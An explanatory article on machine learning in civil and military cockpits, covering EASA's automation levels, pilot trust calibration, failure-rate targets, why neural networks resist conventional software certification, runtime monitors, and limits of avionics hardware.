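# AI in Military and Civil Cockpits: Human-Machine Teaming, Trust and the Limits of Safe Autonomy

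## What does machine learning add to a cockpit that is already automated?

Cockpit automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work. It can hold a heading, follow a planned route, manage engine thrust and, at suitably equipped airports, land the aircraft in fog. Airliners have carried autopilots for decades, and many also have fly-by-wire systems, in which computers convert the pilot's control inputs into movements of the surfaces on the wing and tail. Almost all of this is conventional automation, meaning that engineers wrote its behaviour as rules or control laws.

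Machine learning mainly adds the ability to do jobs that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as picking out a runway or another aircraft in a camera image. Engineers gather examples, or build a simulator that can generate experience, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit. The result is called a machine-learning model, or trained model. Engineers can work out what a control law will do by reading it, but they cannot do the same with a trained model's code. In civil aviation, two safety regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), largely decide whether such software may fly, while armed forces decide for their own aircraft.

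### A written rule and a trained model

An autopilot's altitude hold is a good example of a written control law. The pilot selects an altitude, and the computer compares it with the altitude that the pressure sensors report. In its simplest form the law is one line:

commanded climb rate = K × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

K is a constant that engineers choose. If K is 5 feet per minute for each foot of error, an aircraft 60 feet too low gets a command to climb at 300 feet per minute, and the command shrinks towards zero as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. A real control law has more terms to limit the climb rate, damp oscillations and handle sensor failures, but an engineer can still explain why each term is there and calculate the response to a given error.

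No simple formula describes what a runway looks like. Its appearance changes with sun, rain, snow, worn paint and the angle of approach, and a straight road beside an airport can look like one. A camera system for landing therefore relies on a trained model. EASA studied such a system with the Swiss company Daedalean. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller for other aviation authorities, lists visual landing and detecting other traffic among the agency's concrete use cases.

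Engineers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including runway types, light, visibility, and the range of distances and approach angles. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 treats a correct and complete definition of this domain as a prerequisite for good data. The engineers then collect images across those conditions, and people label them, for instance by marking the four corners of the runway in each one. If the images include no wet runways at dusk, the model has no examples of that condition to learn from.

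Training comes next. The usual model for images is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations joined by numerical weights. The network takes an image and outputs an estimate of where the corners are. A cost function measures how far the estimate lies from the label, and the training algorithm changes the weights a little to bring the cost down, over and over, across the whole collection. In symbols, with N images x₁ to x_N, their labels y₁ to y_N, a network f and weights w, training searches for the w that makes this average small:

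(1/N) × Σ cost( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ )

Engineers choose the network's design and cost function, but training sets the individual weights, and a single weight seldom has a meaning that anyone could check against a requirement. Engineers hold back some of the images from training to check how well the network performs. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) separates training data from validation data, which engineers use to tune settings such as the number of layers, and from test data, which they keep independent of the training set and use to assess performance.

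The engineers then freeze the model, so its weights don't change after the system is installed. In flight, conventional software crops and scales each camera frame, the network locates the runway's corners in it, and more conventional software uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. That position goes to a display or to the flight controls. So even a landing system sold as AI contains a good deal of conventional code.

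A model could also keep learning in service, changing its weights with each landing. It might improve, but it would soon differ from the version the regulator examined. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval.

People often confuse this distinction with the one between deterministic and nondeterministic systems. *Why the Aviation Industry Is Taking a More Cautious Approach to A.I* (Cote, 2025) describes AI as deterministic if its results stay within predefined rules, and as nondeterministic if it learns, adapts and may respond differently to the same input. The article classes PilotEye, a Daedalean system whose neural network detects and classifies nearby aircraft, as nondeterministic. EASA uses a narrower definition, in which a system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. A neural network with fixed weights can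 meet that test. Engineers still cannot easily predict its output for a new image, because that depends on how the image relates to the data used to develop the model. EASA prefers to call this unpredictability. Its narrower definition is more helpful because freezing a model makes its outputs repeatable but not necessarily correct.

### Why some say AI is already there and others say it is decades away

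Both claims can be true, because the speakers often mean different things by "AI". EASA's roadmap uses a broad definition from the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, which describes AI as technology that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, that nearly describes an autopilot. EASA's concept paper avoids the problem by stating that it does not target rule-based algorithms that are already certified.

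Public discussion uses the term "AI" more loosely. Robin Riedel, an airline pilot and McKinsey partner whom Cote interviewed, rejected the idea that AI is 30 years off, saying, "It's already in the cockpit." Alongside his remark, Cote mentions autopilots, fly-by-wire and synthetic vision (a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead), but concedes that none of these is an AI copilot. Riedel's claim is plainly right if it is about capable software in general, but it offers little information about trained models in safety-critical functions.

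In 2023 EASA expected the first approvals of AI assistance around 2025, human-AI teaming in large airliners around 2035, and autonomous flight probably after 2050. It based these dates on the expectations of the industry's main companies and called the 2035 date a prediction, not a formal target, so the dates are weak evidence of what will be technically possible. EASA also reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can modify their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. A drone that flies a whole mission unaided towards a goal that people gave it counts only as "advanced automation", though military writers and journalists would usually call it autonomous.

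### EASA's four levels

EASA's scale describes a system more precisely, by how much of the deciding and acting it takes over. The scale draws on a model that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which splits any task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels.

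| Level | What the system does | Who has authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | The crew; the system has no part in decisions | Software sorts engine readings in the background (illustrative) |
| 1: assistance | Supports what the pilot perceives, analyses or chooses | The pilot, in full | The system suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot confirms or changes it |
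| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The pilot, in full (2A) or in part (2B) | The system configures the aircraft for an approach that the pilot has decided on |
| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no human intervention at the time | The system; a person can override it after an alert (3A), or nobody is involved (3B) | The cockpit is empty, and a remote operator supervising several drones ends one flight after an alert |

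Level 1 is also split in two. At 1A the system improves the information given to the pilot, and at 1B it proposes a course of action. The split at Level 2 matters more for the future of airliners. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, meaning one pilot at the controls for some or all of a flight that now requires two. The pilot and the software would talk in ordinary language, divide the work and change that division during the flight.

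EASA's scale applies only to systems that contain a trained model, so a conventional autopilot has no level, even when it flies an entire approach and landing. A Level 1 system may therefore have far less control over the aircraft than the conventional equipment beside it. EASA classifies an AI-based system once, by its highest capability, so its level does not change during a flight as an autopilot's mode does. What regulators will accept at each level depends heavily on how bad a failure could be.

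### How aviation grades failures

Civil regulators sort failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. A minor failure gives the crew slightly more to do. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or the crew's ability to cope. A hazardous failure reduces them so far that the crew may no longer perform their tasks reliably, and it may seriously injure or kill a small number of the people aboard. A catastrophic failure means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. (There is also a class below minor, for failures with no effect on safety.)

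The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. For large aircraft the usual ceilings are one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Mathematicians did not derive the last figure from first principles. Accident records had suggested roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to the aircraft's own systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, engineers then supposed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and shared the total equally among them:

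10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

According to a training company's restatement of EASA's guidance, regulators "assumed, arbitrarily" that there were about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions (Sassofia, 2024). The target is therefore a convention, and it applies to each condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 90 million hours. At the permitted rate of one per billion flight hours, the expected number of occurrences of any one catastrophic failure is 0.09. This fits the verbal definition in Sassofia (2024) of an "extremely improbable" failure as one not anticipated during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Test flights alone could not come close to demonstrating such a rate, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Regulators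 also don't rely on the number alone. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on how manufacturers can show that their systems are safe, the FAA calls for designs in which a single failure does not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The severity of a failure depends on the job the system does, so the same trained model can fall into different classes. If the runway camera only draws a box on a display in clear weather, missing the runway is probably a minor failure, because the pilot can look out of the window. If the same camera steers the aircraft in fog, with nothing else to check it against, a wrong position close to the ground could be catastrophic.

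### Teaming, reliance and trust

Whether the pilot catches a wrong output depends on how the pilot and the system work together. In supervision, the older arrangement, a person monitors a system and steps in when necessary. In human-machine teaming, the person and the system share a task and each adjusts to the other. EASA applies its own term, "human-AI teaming", to all of Level 2 but distinguishes two forms. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the pilot towards the pilot's own goal, and designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration (2B), the two work towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks in real time. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Only collaboration involves much adjustment on both sides, so a good deal of what the industry calls teaming is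 closer to supervision with better communication.

Reliance is when a pilot acts on a system's output, or leaves a task to it, without checking. Trust is the expectation behind that behaviour. An overloaded pilot may rely on a system he or she does not much trust because there is no time to do anything else. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand.

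The last few words of that definition matter because a system's reliability can change with conditions. A traffic detector might find 99 of 100 nearby aircraft in clear air but only 80 of 100 in haze. A pilot who relies on it equally in both conditions has poor calibration, even if that reliance would suit the detector's average performance. EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust among the problems of AI-based systems. Telling pilots to be more sceptical would reduce over-trust, which lets wrong outputs through, but increase under-trust, which leads pilots to dismiss correct warnings.

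### An assistant in the cockpit and an aircraft alongside it

"Teaming" can also mean a pilot working with a separate aircraft, which brings quite different dangers. Air forces are developing collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed and partly autonomous jets meant to fly with crewed fighters under a person's direction.

A pilot using an assistant in the cockpit also has other instruments, a window and a set of controls. The assistant causes harm mainly when the pilot believes a wrong output, ignores a correct one, or fails to catch an automatic action in time. The risk falls mainly on the people on board.

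A pilot flying with a CCA knows about it only what he or she can see from a distance and what arrives over a data link, which an enemy may jam. The pilot cannot take hold of its controls and is also flying a fighter. Nobody is aboard the CCA, so its loss need not kill anyone. The danger is that it will collide with the crewed aircraft or, if it carries weapons, attack the wrong target. A safety target that regulators derived from accidents to large crewed aircraft does not fit a CCA well.

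The method of training may differ too. People can label a runway in a photograph, but an air fight has no list of correct moves to copy. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model goes through a great many simulated trials and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a higher score. EASA left this method out of its 2024 guidance. A proposed new issue, published in June, covers it, along with operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026), but the agency's rules apply to civil aviation, not combat aircraft. A good record for a landing camera is therefore little evidence that a jet can safely choose its own manoeuvres close to a crewed fighter, and success in simulated or test dogfights is equally little evidence that an airline pilot should rely on the camera.

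## Why is a trained model hard to test for flight?

Civil regulators approve flight software largely by examining how its developers specified, built and tested it. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the main standard for this process, DO-178C, as the primary document that EASA, the FAA and Canada's regulator use for aircraft software. The standard suits conventional automation because engineers can trace each piece of behaviour to a written requirement. A trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, which no written requirement explains. Engineers can still test the model, but without most of the evidence that normally makes a modest amount of testing acceptable.

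### How conventional flight software gains approval

Safety engineers first give the software a development assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence and more checks by people who did not write the code.

Developers then write requirements in layers. For the altitude hold described earlier, a high-level requirement might be that the autopilot shall never command a climb of more than 1,000 feet per minute. A low-level requirement would then state this precisely enough to program, saying that if the calculated command exceeds 1,000, the output is 1,000. A programmer writes the line of code that does this. A tester works from the requirement and simulates an aircraft that is 300 feet too low. With K at 5, the formula gives 1,500 feet per minute, so the test passes only if the output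 is 1,000.

Traceability means that records link requirements, code and tests in both directions. An inspector can check that every requirement has code and a test, and can trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves. If a line traces back to no requirement, the software may do something that nobody asked for.

Structural coverage checks the tests themselves by recording which parts of the code run during testing. If the line that limits the climb never runs, the testers missed a case, the requirements have a gap, or the program doesn't need the line. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B every decision must also come out both true and false, and at level A the developers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the result on its own. Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, but it is useful because different behaviour in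 a written program mostly comes from different lines, so a line that never ran is a sign of untested behaviour.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Engineers can still write high-level requirements for a trained model. For example, they can require a landing camera to find the runway's corners to a stated accuracy, in stated conditions, on a stated share of images. The difficulty starts with the more detailed requirements below these. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that the detailed behaviour emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements, and that people cannot interpret the weights. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint on what aviation certification can teach other fields, a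 network has no low-level design to trace, because its real source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

The program that runs a network is short and conventional. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. Developers can write requirements for that arithmetic and trace and test every line of it. But the same code could run a network that finds runways or one that finds cracks in an engine blade. The two would differ only in their weights, which the tracing does not cover.

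Code coverage fails as a measure of testing for a related reason. Every image passes through the same lines of code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that all the neurons take part in processing every input, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, even if the image is of a blank wall rather than a runway. The figure is accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour remains untested.

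The network that flies may also differ slightly from the one that developers trained. They train it on powerful computers and often shrink it afterwards, by removing connections that seem to matter little or by storing each weight with fewer bits. Bello and colleagues add that any change after the freeze reopens the whole qualification process, which makes even a small improvement expensive.

Part of the chain can be rebuilt with statistics. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails when the network misses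 the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses it in one image out of ten, and each image is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005

That is one taxi operation in 20,000, well within the limit of one in 5,000. An inspector can now trace a requirement on the network (miss no more than 10% of images) to a safety objective for the aircraft, even though they can't trace any individual weight to anything.

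Pai gives a reason for treating the images as independent trials, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Twelve pictures of the same sign, taken within a few seconds in the same light, have a lot in common. In the extreme case, where the network finds the sign in all 12 or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten.

### The black-box objection and the engineers' reply

At a Royal Aeronautical Society webinar in November 2020, Monty Christy, the founder of a London aerospace company, raised an objection that many people still make. "The problem is the black box where we don't fully understand what's going on," he said, as Aviation Today reported. Christy wanted a "white box" with full traceability, so that engineers could find out why a system had failed and stop the fault before it reached anything critical to safety. He thought this might require a new programming language.

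No white box exists for large networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) tries to get closer to one by studying the features that a network computes to locate a runway's corners in an image. The paper concedes that a full account of a deep network remains out of reach because modern models have too many interacting parts. It says engineers often fall back on scoring the network on data held back from training.

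Engineers can partly answer Christy by pointing out that a frozen model gives repeatable outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues go further, saying the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable because they follow the statistics of the training data. That claim is too strong if it means an engineer can predict the output for a new image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* errs in the other direction by treating a network's output as non-deterministic by design. If that were true, repeated tests would be useless even for a frozen model.

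Repeatability lets an investigator feed the recorded image back into the network after a failure, get the same wrong answer, and then change one thing at a time to look for the cause. It also lets a regulator know that the model in service behaves as it did in the tests, at least on the test images.

However, a frozen model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, which is why Pai calls its responses systematic. If worn paint and a low sun cause a network to place the runway 50 metres too far left, restarting the computer won't help. A second computer running the same network won't help either, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment. Duplicate hardware improves safety because two computers seldom break at once, but copies of a model don't fail independently. Separately developed versions may not either. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying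 the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot simply assume that programs written by different teams fail independently.

It may seem odd to speak of a failure rate at all when every output is fixed. Pai's answer is that the chance comes from the world, which decides what the camera will photograph next. If E(x) is 1 when the model gives a wrong answer to input x and 0 when it gives a right one, then

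P(failure) = Σ E(x) × P(x), over all possible inputs x

A model's measured failure rate depends on the conditions it flies in as well as on the model itself, so it can change when an operator opens a new route. Suppose a network fails on every approach to a wet runway at dusk and nowhere else. An airline that makes 2% of its approaches in those conditions would measure a failure rate of one in 50, while one that makes 0.1% of its approaches in them would measure one in 1,000 with identical software.

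### Three billion hours

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with machine learning. Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, engineers need a test long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

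e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 3 billion hours

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 3 million hours a year, so it would need 1,000 years to reach the required 3 billion hours, assuming no failures. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. For milder failures, the same formula gives a much more manageable number of hours.

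| Worst effect of a failure | Usual ceiling | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation for ordinary software, using a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of recording how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extending the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied a wait of about 340,000 years to find the last bug that needed fixing.

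Nobody has proved a conventional autopilot through three billion hours of testing either, so a critic who rejects neural networks only because they lack those hours would have to ground the existing fleet as well. Pai explains that the guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a rigorous development process instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who similarly concluded in 1993 that when software must be extremely dependable, no one can confirm numerically that it reaches the required level.

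The break in traceability matters because regulators can accept conventional software without statistical proof only by relying on other evidence, namely requirements, readable code, traces and coverage. With a neural network, they have neither the statistical proof nor most of that other evidence. Whatever replaces the missing evidence has to justify roughly as much confidence as being able to read the program.

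Testing alone can provide much of the evidence needed for functions whose failure would matter little. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, estimates in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that about 200 days of testing can show a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence. For this, he says, the test environment has to resemble the future operating environment closely enough, the testers have to recognise every failure, and they normally have to start again after a change to the software. The first condition is the hardest for a camera system to meet, because its operating environment is everything that might appear in front of an aircraft.

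Testing every possible input would avoid the need for statistics, and it is practical for very simple programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a set-up in which a 32-core computer could, within 24 hours, test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags, which is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations. But a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

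### What a test set can miss

Nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle that no working camera would produce. Engineers only need the network to be right about images a camera could produce, but they have no list of these, so they collect a sample and hope it is representative.

A test on sample data fails most obviously when conditions in service differ from those in the sample. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change in how a scene looks from a change in what it contains. Frost on the lens or a new model of camera changes the look, while a construction vehicle parked on the runway changes the content. Networks tend to perform worse after either change, and they often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the confidence score is an unreliable warning of error.

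Their runway experiment also shows that a large data set can have little variety. The public collection they used has 12,212 synthetic training images, made with Google Earth Studio. They put all the images of a given runway in either the training or the validation group, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a network could score well by remembering it. The 6,410 images left for training showed only 22 runways. They also excluded the real photographs from their test set, since the network had trained only on synthetic images. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the score would be weak evidence of how the network would perform with a camera on an actual aircraft.

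Rare events cause a different problem. If a condition occurs in one approach out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 approaches has a 37% chance of not including it. Even if the sample does include it, a network that always fails in that condition can score 99.99%. The average doesn't show where the errors fall, which is what a safety engineer most wants to know. Engineers do add rare cases deliberately, but they can only add cases that somebody has thought of.

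Networks can also be sensitive to very small changes in their input. People have designed "adversarial" images that look unchanged to a human but cause a network to give a wrong answer. Even if deliberate attacks on an airliner's landing cameras are unlikely, sensor noise or slight haze might cause similar errors by accident. To test for this, Dario and colleagues applied brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and electronic noise to 2,212 test images, each at three strengths, for a total of 33,180 altered images. Such a test is worthwhile and takes little effort, but it doesn't show how a network would handle other kinds of corruption, or fog and blur together.

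### Restricting where the model works

At the 2020 webinar, Wes Ryan of the FAA said that the key to certifying Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that lands a light aircraft at the press of a button, was to limit where and how people could use it. This is more practical than trying to explain a model's inner workings. For trained models, the operational design domain sets these limits, so engineers only have to show that the network works within them.

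Dario and colleagues use a domain of this kind. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its centreline, with limits on its pitch, roll and yaw. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, and the approach must be in clear daylight with no fog or rain. They found that only 64% of the public training images fell within the geometric limits. They could not check the weather and lighting limits because the collection had no information about those conditions.

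Defining the domain is also difficult. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the ranges of individual parameters from the relationships between them. An expert can easily state a maximum wind speed and a minimum visibility, but would find it much harder to specify in advance how landing speed varies with wind, rain and visibility together. The expert's definition is therefore often incomplete.

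One proposal is to derive the operating domain from recorded operations instead. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point whose influence fades with distance, and a new condition counts as inside the domain if the combined influence of the anchors there is high enough. This method captures combinations of conditions that an expert would overlook, and the same data always give the same result. But it cannot include safe conditions that nobody recorded, and the model can still be wrong where data exist. A deeper problem is that engineers turn to machine learning mostly for tasks whose conditions they cannot fully specify, yet they must specify those conditions to make the safety argument.

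### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Within the domain, EASA wants developers to supply learning assurance, which is planned evidence that a model's data, training and testing make it fit for its intended function. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the left side going down from aircraft requirements to code and the right side going up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA's version for trained models is a W because the team goes down and up twice.

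In the first V, the team turns the aircraft's requirements into requirements for the network and its data. It then prepares the images, checks them for errors and gaps, trains the network and verifies it on the independent test data. In the second V, the team converts the trained network into the version that will run on the aircraft, checks that the conversion has not degraded it and integrates it with the conventional software. The team then goes back to confirm that the data and the learning process were sound and that the whole system meets its original requirements.

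Traceability takes a different form for a trained model. An auditor can trace a particular version of the model back to the images, labels, settings and training run that produced it. If the network fails on wet runways, the auditor can check whether the training set included images of them. But the auditor can't find the part of the network that handles wet runways and read it.

EASA and Daedalean had examined every step of the W by May 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). The hard part is finding methods good enough for each step. EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to look for them. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they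 tried could isolate even a subset of those factors. The methods helped organise an assessment, but their results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a broader concern that the industry's draft standard, which also follows the W, puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The concern has some force, because good process is persuasive evidence for conventional software partly because inspectors can also read the code. Inspectors can't read a trained network in the same way, and a team could follow every step carefully and still produce a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the grass beside the runways in its training images. Testing may expose this, but only if the test images show grass of a different colour.

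The evidence so far is strongest for less critical functions. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work that fits machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, including runway sign classification. They conclude that the more critical levels, A and B, need dedicated methods.

### Bounds on generalisation

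A model generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Generalisation bounds are an attempt to put a guaranteed limit on how much worse it could be. Pai uses a standard one. If engineers measure an error rate on n independent samples, the chance that the true rate differs from it by more than ε is at most δ, provided that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the "no entry" example, Pai wants the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, and calculates that this requires 26,393 samples. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The samples must also be independent, and 26,393 frames from a few dozen taxi runs would not be.

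This version of the bound needs a large set of fresh test data. Other versions calculate a limit from the training results and some measure of the network's complexity, which would be useful where test data are scarce. However, they have to allow for all the ways a flexible model could have memorised its examples. For a large network, this allowance can become so big that the bound shows only that the error rate is below 100%.

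Galibert and colleagues applied generalisation bounds to aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to add confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. The researchers also warn that some complexity measures in the literature are negatively correlated with generalisation, so optimising for them could make a model worse.

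Even a tight bound holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples. It can reduce the worry that engineers were lucky with their test set, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in a volcanic ash cloud if the samples contain none.

### Mathematical proof

Formal verification replaces samples with proof. A typical property concerns one image x. It states that for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the network's estimate of the runway's position moves by no more than some allowed distance d:

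if |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ d

One family of methods turns the network into a set of equations and inequalities and has a solver search for an input that violates the required property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for all the images in question, including those that nobody generated. The search can take a long time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in all cases as the network grows. Another family, abstract interpretation, tracks whole regions of inputs through the network, using approximations that never leave out a possible output. It can handle larger networks, but it may fail to prove a property that is true.

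Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that a comparison of tools for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and scalable. Collision avoidance is a favourable case because its network takes a few numbers as input, such as the range and bearing of the other aircraft, rather than an image.

Galibert and colleagues found that, with present technology, most provable properties of a network are local, meaning that they hold around particular inputs and not across the whole domain. A proof that small changes to a picture won't alter the network's estimate also doesn't establish that the estimate is right. If the network mistakes a road for a runway, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake in slightly different light. To prove that a network finds every runway, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of what every runway looks like, which might make the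 network unnecessary.

### Monitors in flight

Since none of these methods can rule out a wrong output, designers can try to catch one in flight. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler system that watches the model and switches to a safe alternative when a limit is crossed. The US Air Force's X-62A, a test jet that trained models have flown, has safety limits based on the same idea. This approach is attractive for certification because engineers may be able to approve the monitor and the alternative by conventional means and so depend less on the model.

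Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. Their first monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. It consists of written rules, so engineers can verify it in the usual way, but it will accept an image taken from the right place even if there is ice on the lens.

A second monitor looks for images unlike the training set. It measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of visual variation and the number of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images. This might catch the ice, but it would probably miss a truck on the runway, which hardly changes the average brightness. It could also reject many harmless images. If 1% of ordinary images are extreme on each of the four measures, up to 4% will be rejected.

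The third monitor checks certain values inside the network. During development it records the ranges of these values when the network is right, and in flight it rejects any output produced when they fall outside those ranges. It is the only one of the three monitors designed to catch errors on familiar-looking images. It is also the hardest to justify to an inspector, because nobody can explain what the internal values mean.

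A monitor's score should count both the wrong outputs it accepts and the correct ones it rejects. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 40 of those wrong outputs along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Ten wrong outputs still get through, and the system loses a tenth of its correct outputs. Stricter limits would let fewer wrong outputs through but reject more correct ones. If the system rejects too much, pilots may stop using it.

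The strongest argument for monitors is that a network and a monitor together can be far more reliable than either alone. If the network fails on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, a dangerous output gets through on only one approach in 10 million. Testers can show the network's failure rate with 95% confidence by flying about 30,000 approaches without a failure, which is feasible.

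The second figure is harder to show, because the monitor must catch about 3,000 network failures without missing any. At one failure per 10,000 approaches, that many would take 30 million approaches to occur naturally. Engineers would have to provoke failures artificially, for instance with corrupted images, and the monitor may catch these more reliably than natural ones. Multiplying the two figures is also valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the failures that actually happen than the ones in the test. A monitor built from the same training images as the network could well fail in the same situations.

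There must also be a safe alternative when the monitor rejects an image. In clear weather at 1,000 feet, the pilot can look out of the window and land by hand, but in fog at 100 feet the pilot may see nothing and have to abandon the landing and climb away. The designers therefore have to show that the aircraft can climb away safely from every height at which the monitor might reject an image.

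## What can aircraft computers run?

The model, its monitor and the safe alternative all have to run on computers aboard the aircraft. These computers are usually much slower and have much less memory than the machines developers use to train models. Physical limits explain part of the gap, and the cost of getting a new processor approved explains much of the rest. Memory is the easiest limit to calculate. Timing is harder because engineers must prove the longest time a calculation could take, and the chips that run neural networks fastest are among the hardest to analyse.

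### Space, heat and old processors

An avionics computer has to fit into a small space, draw its power from the aircraft's generators and withstand vibration and extreme temperatures. Nearly all the power it uses turns into heat. An Nvidia RTX 4090, the desktop graphics card that Christensen and colleagues used to train collision-avoidance networks, can draw about 450 watts. Fans can remove that much heat in an office, but thin air at high altitude carries away less heat, and a heavier cooling system increases fuel use.

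Aircraft stay in service for decades, and they often keep their processors for a long time because the evidence for approval covers a particular chip. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) acknowledged that modern hardware could hold the 2-gigabyte table they were working with, but they wanted something that would run on old avionics because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a GE flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, far less than an ordinary phone has.

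The memory that a model's weights need is simple to work out:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A network with one million parameters at 4 bytes each takes 4 MB, which fits easily in the GE computer's memory. A language model with seven billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes 14 GB, about 27 times that computer's memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut this to 3.5 GB, which is still nearly seven times the computer's memory.

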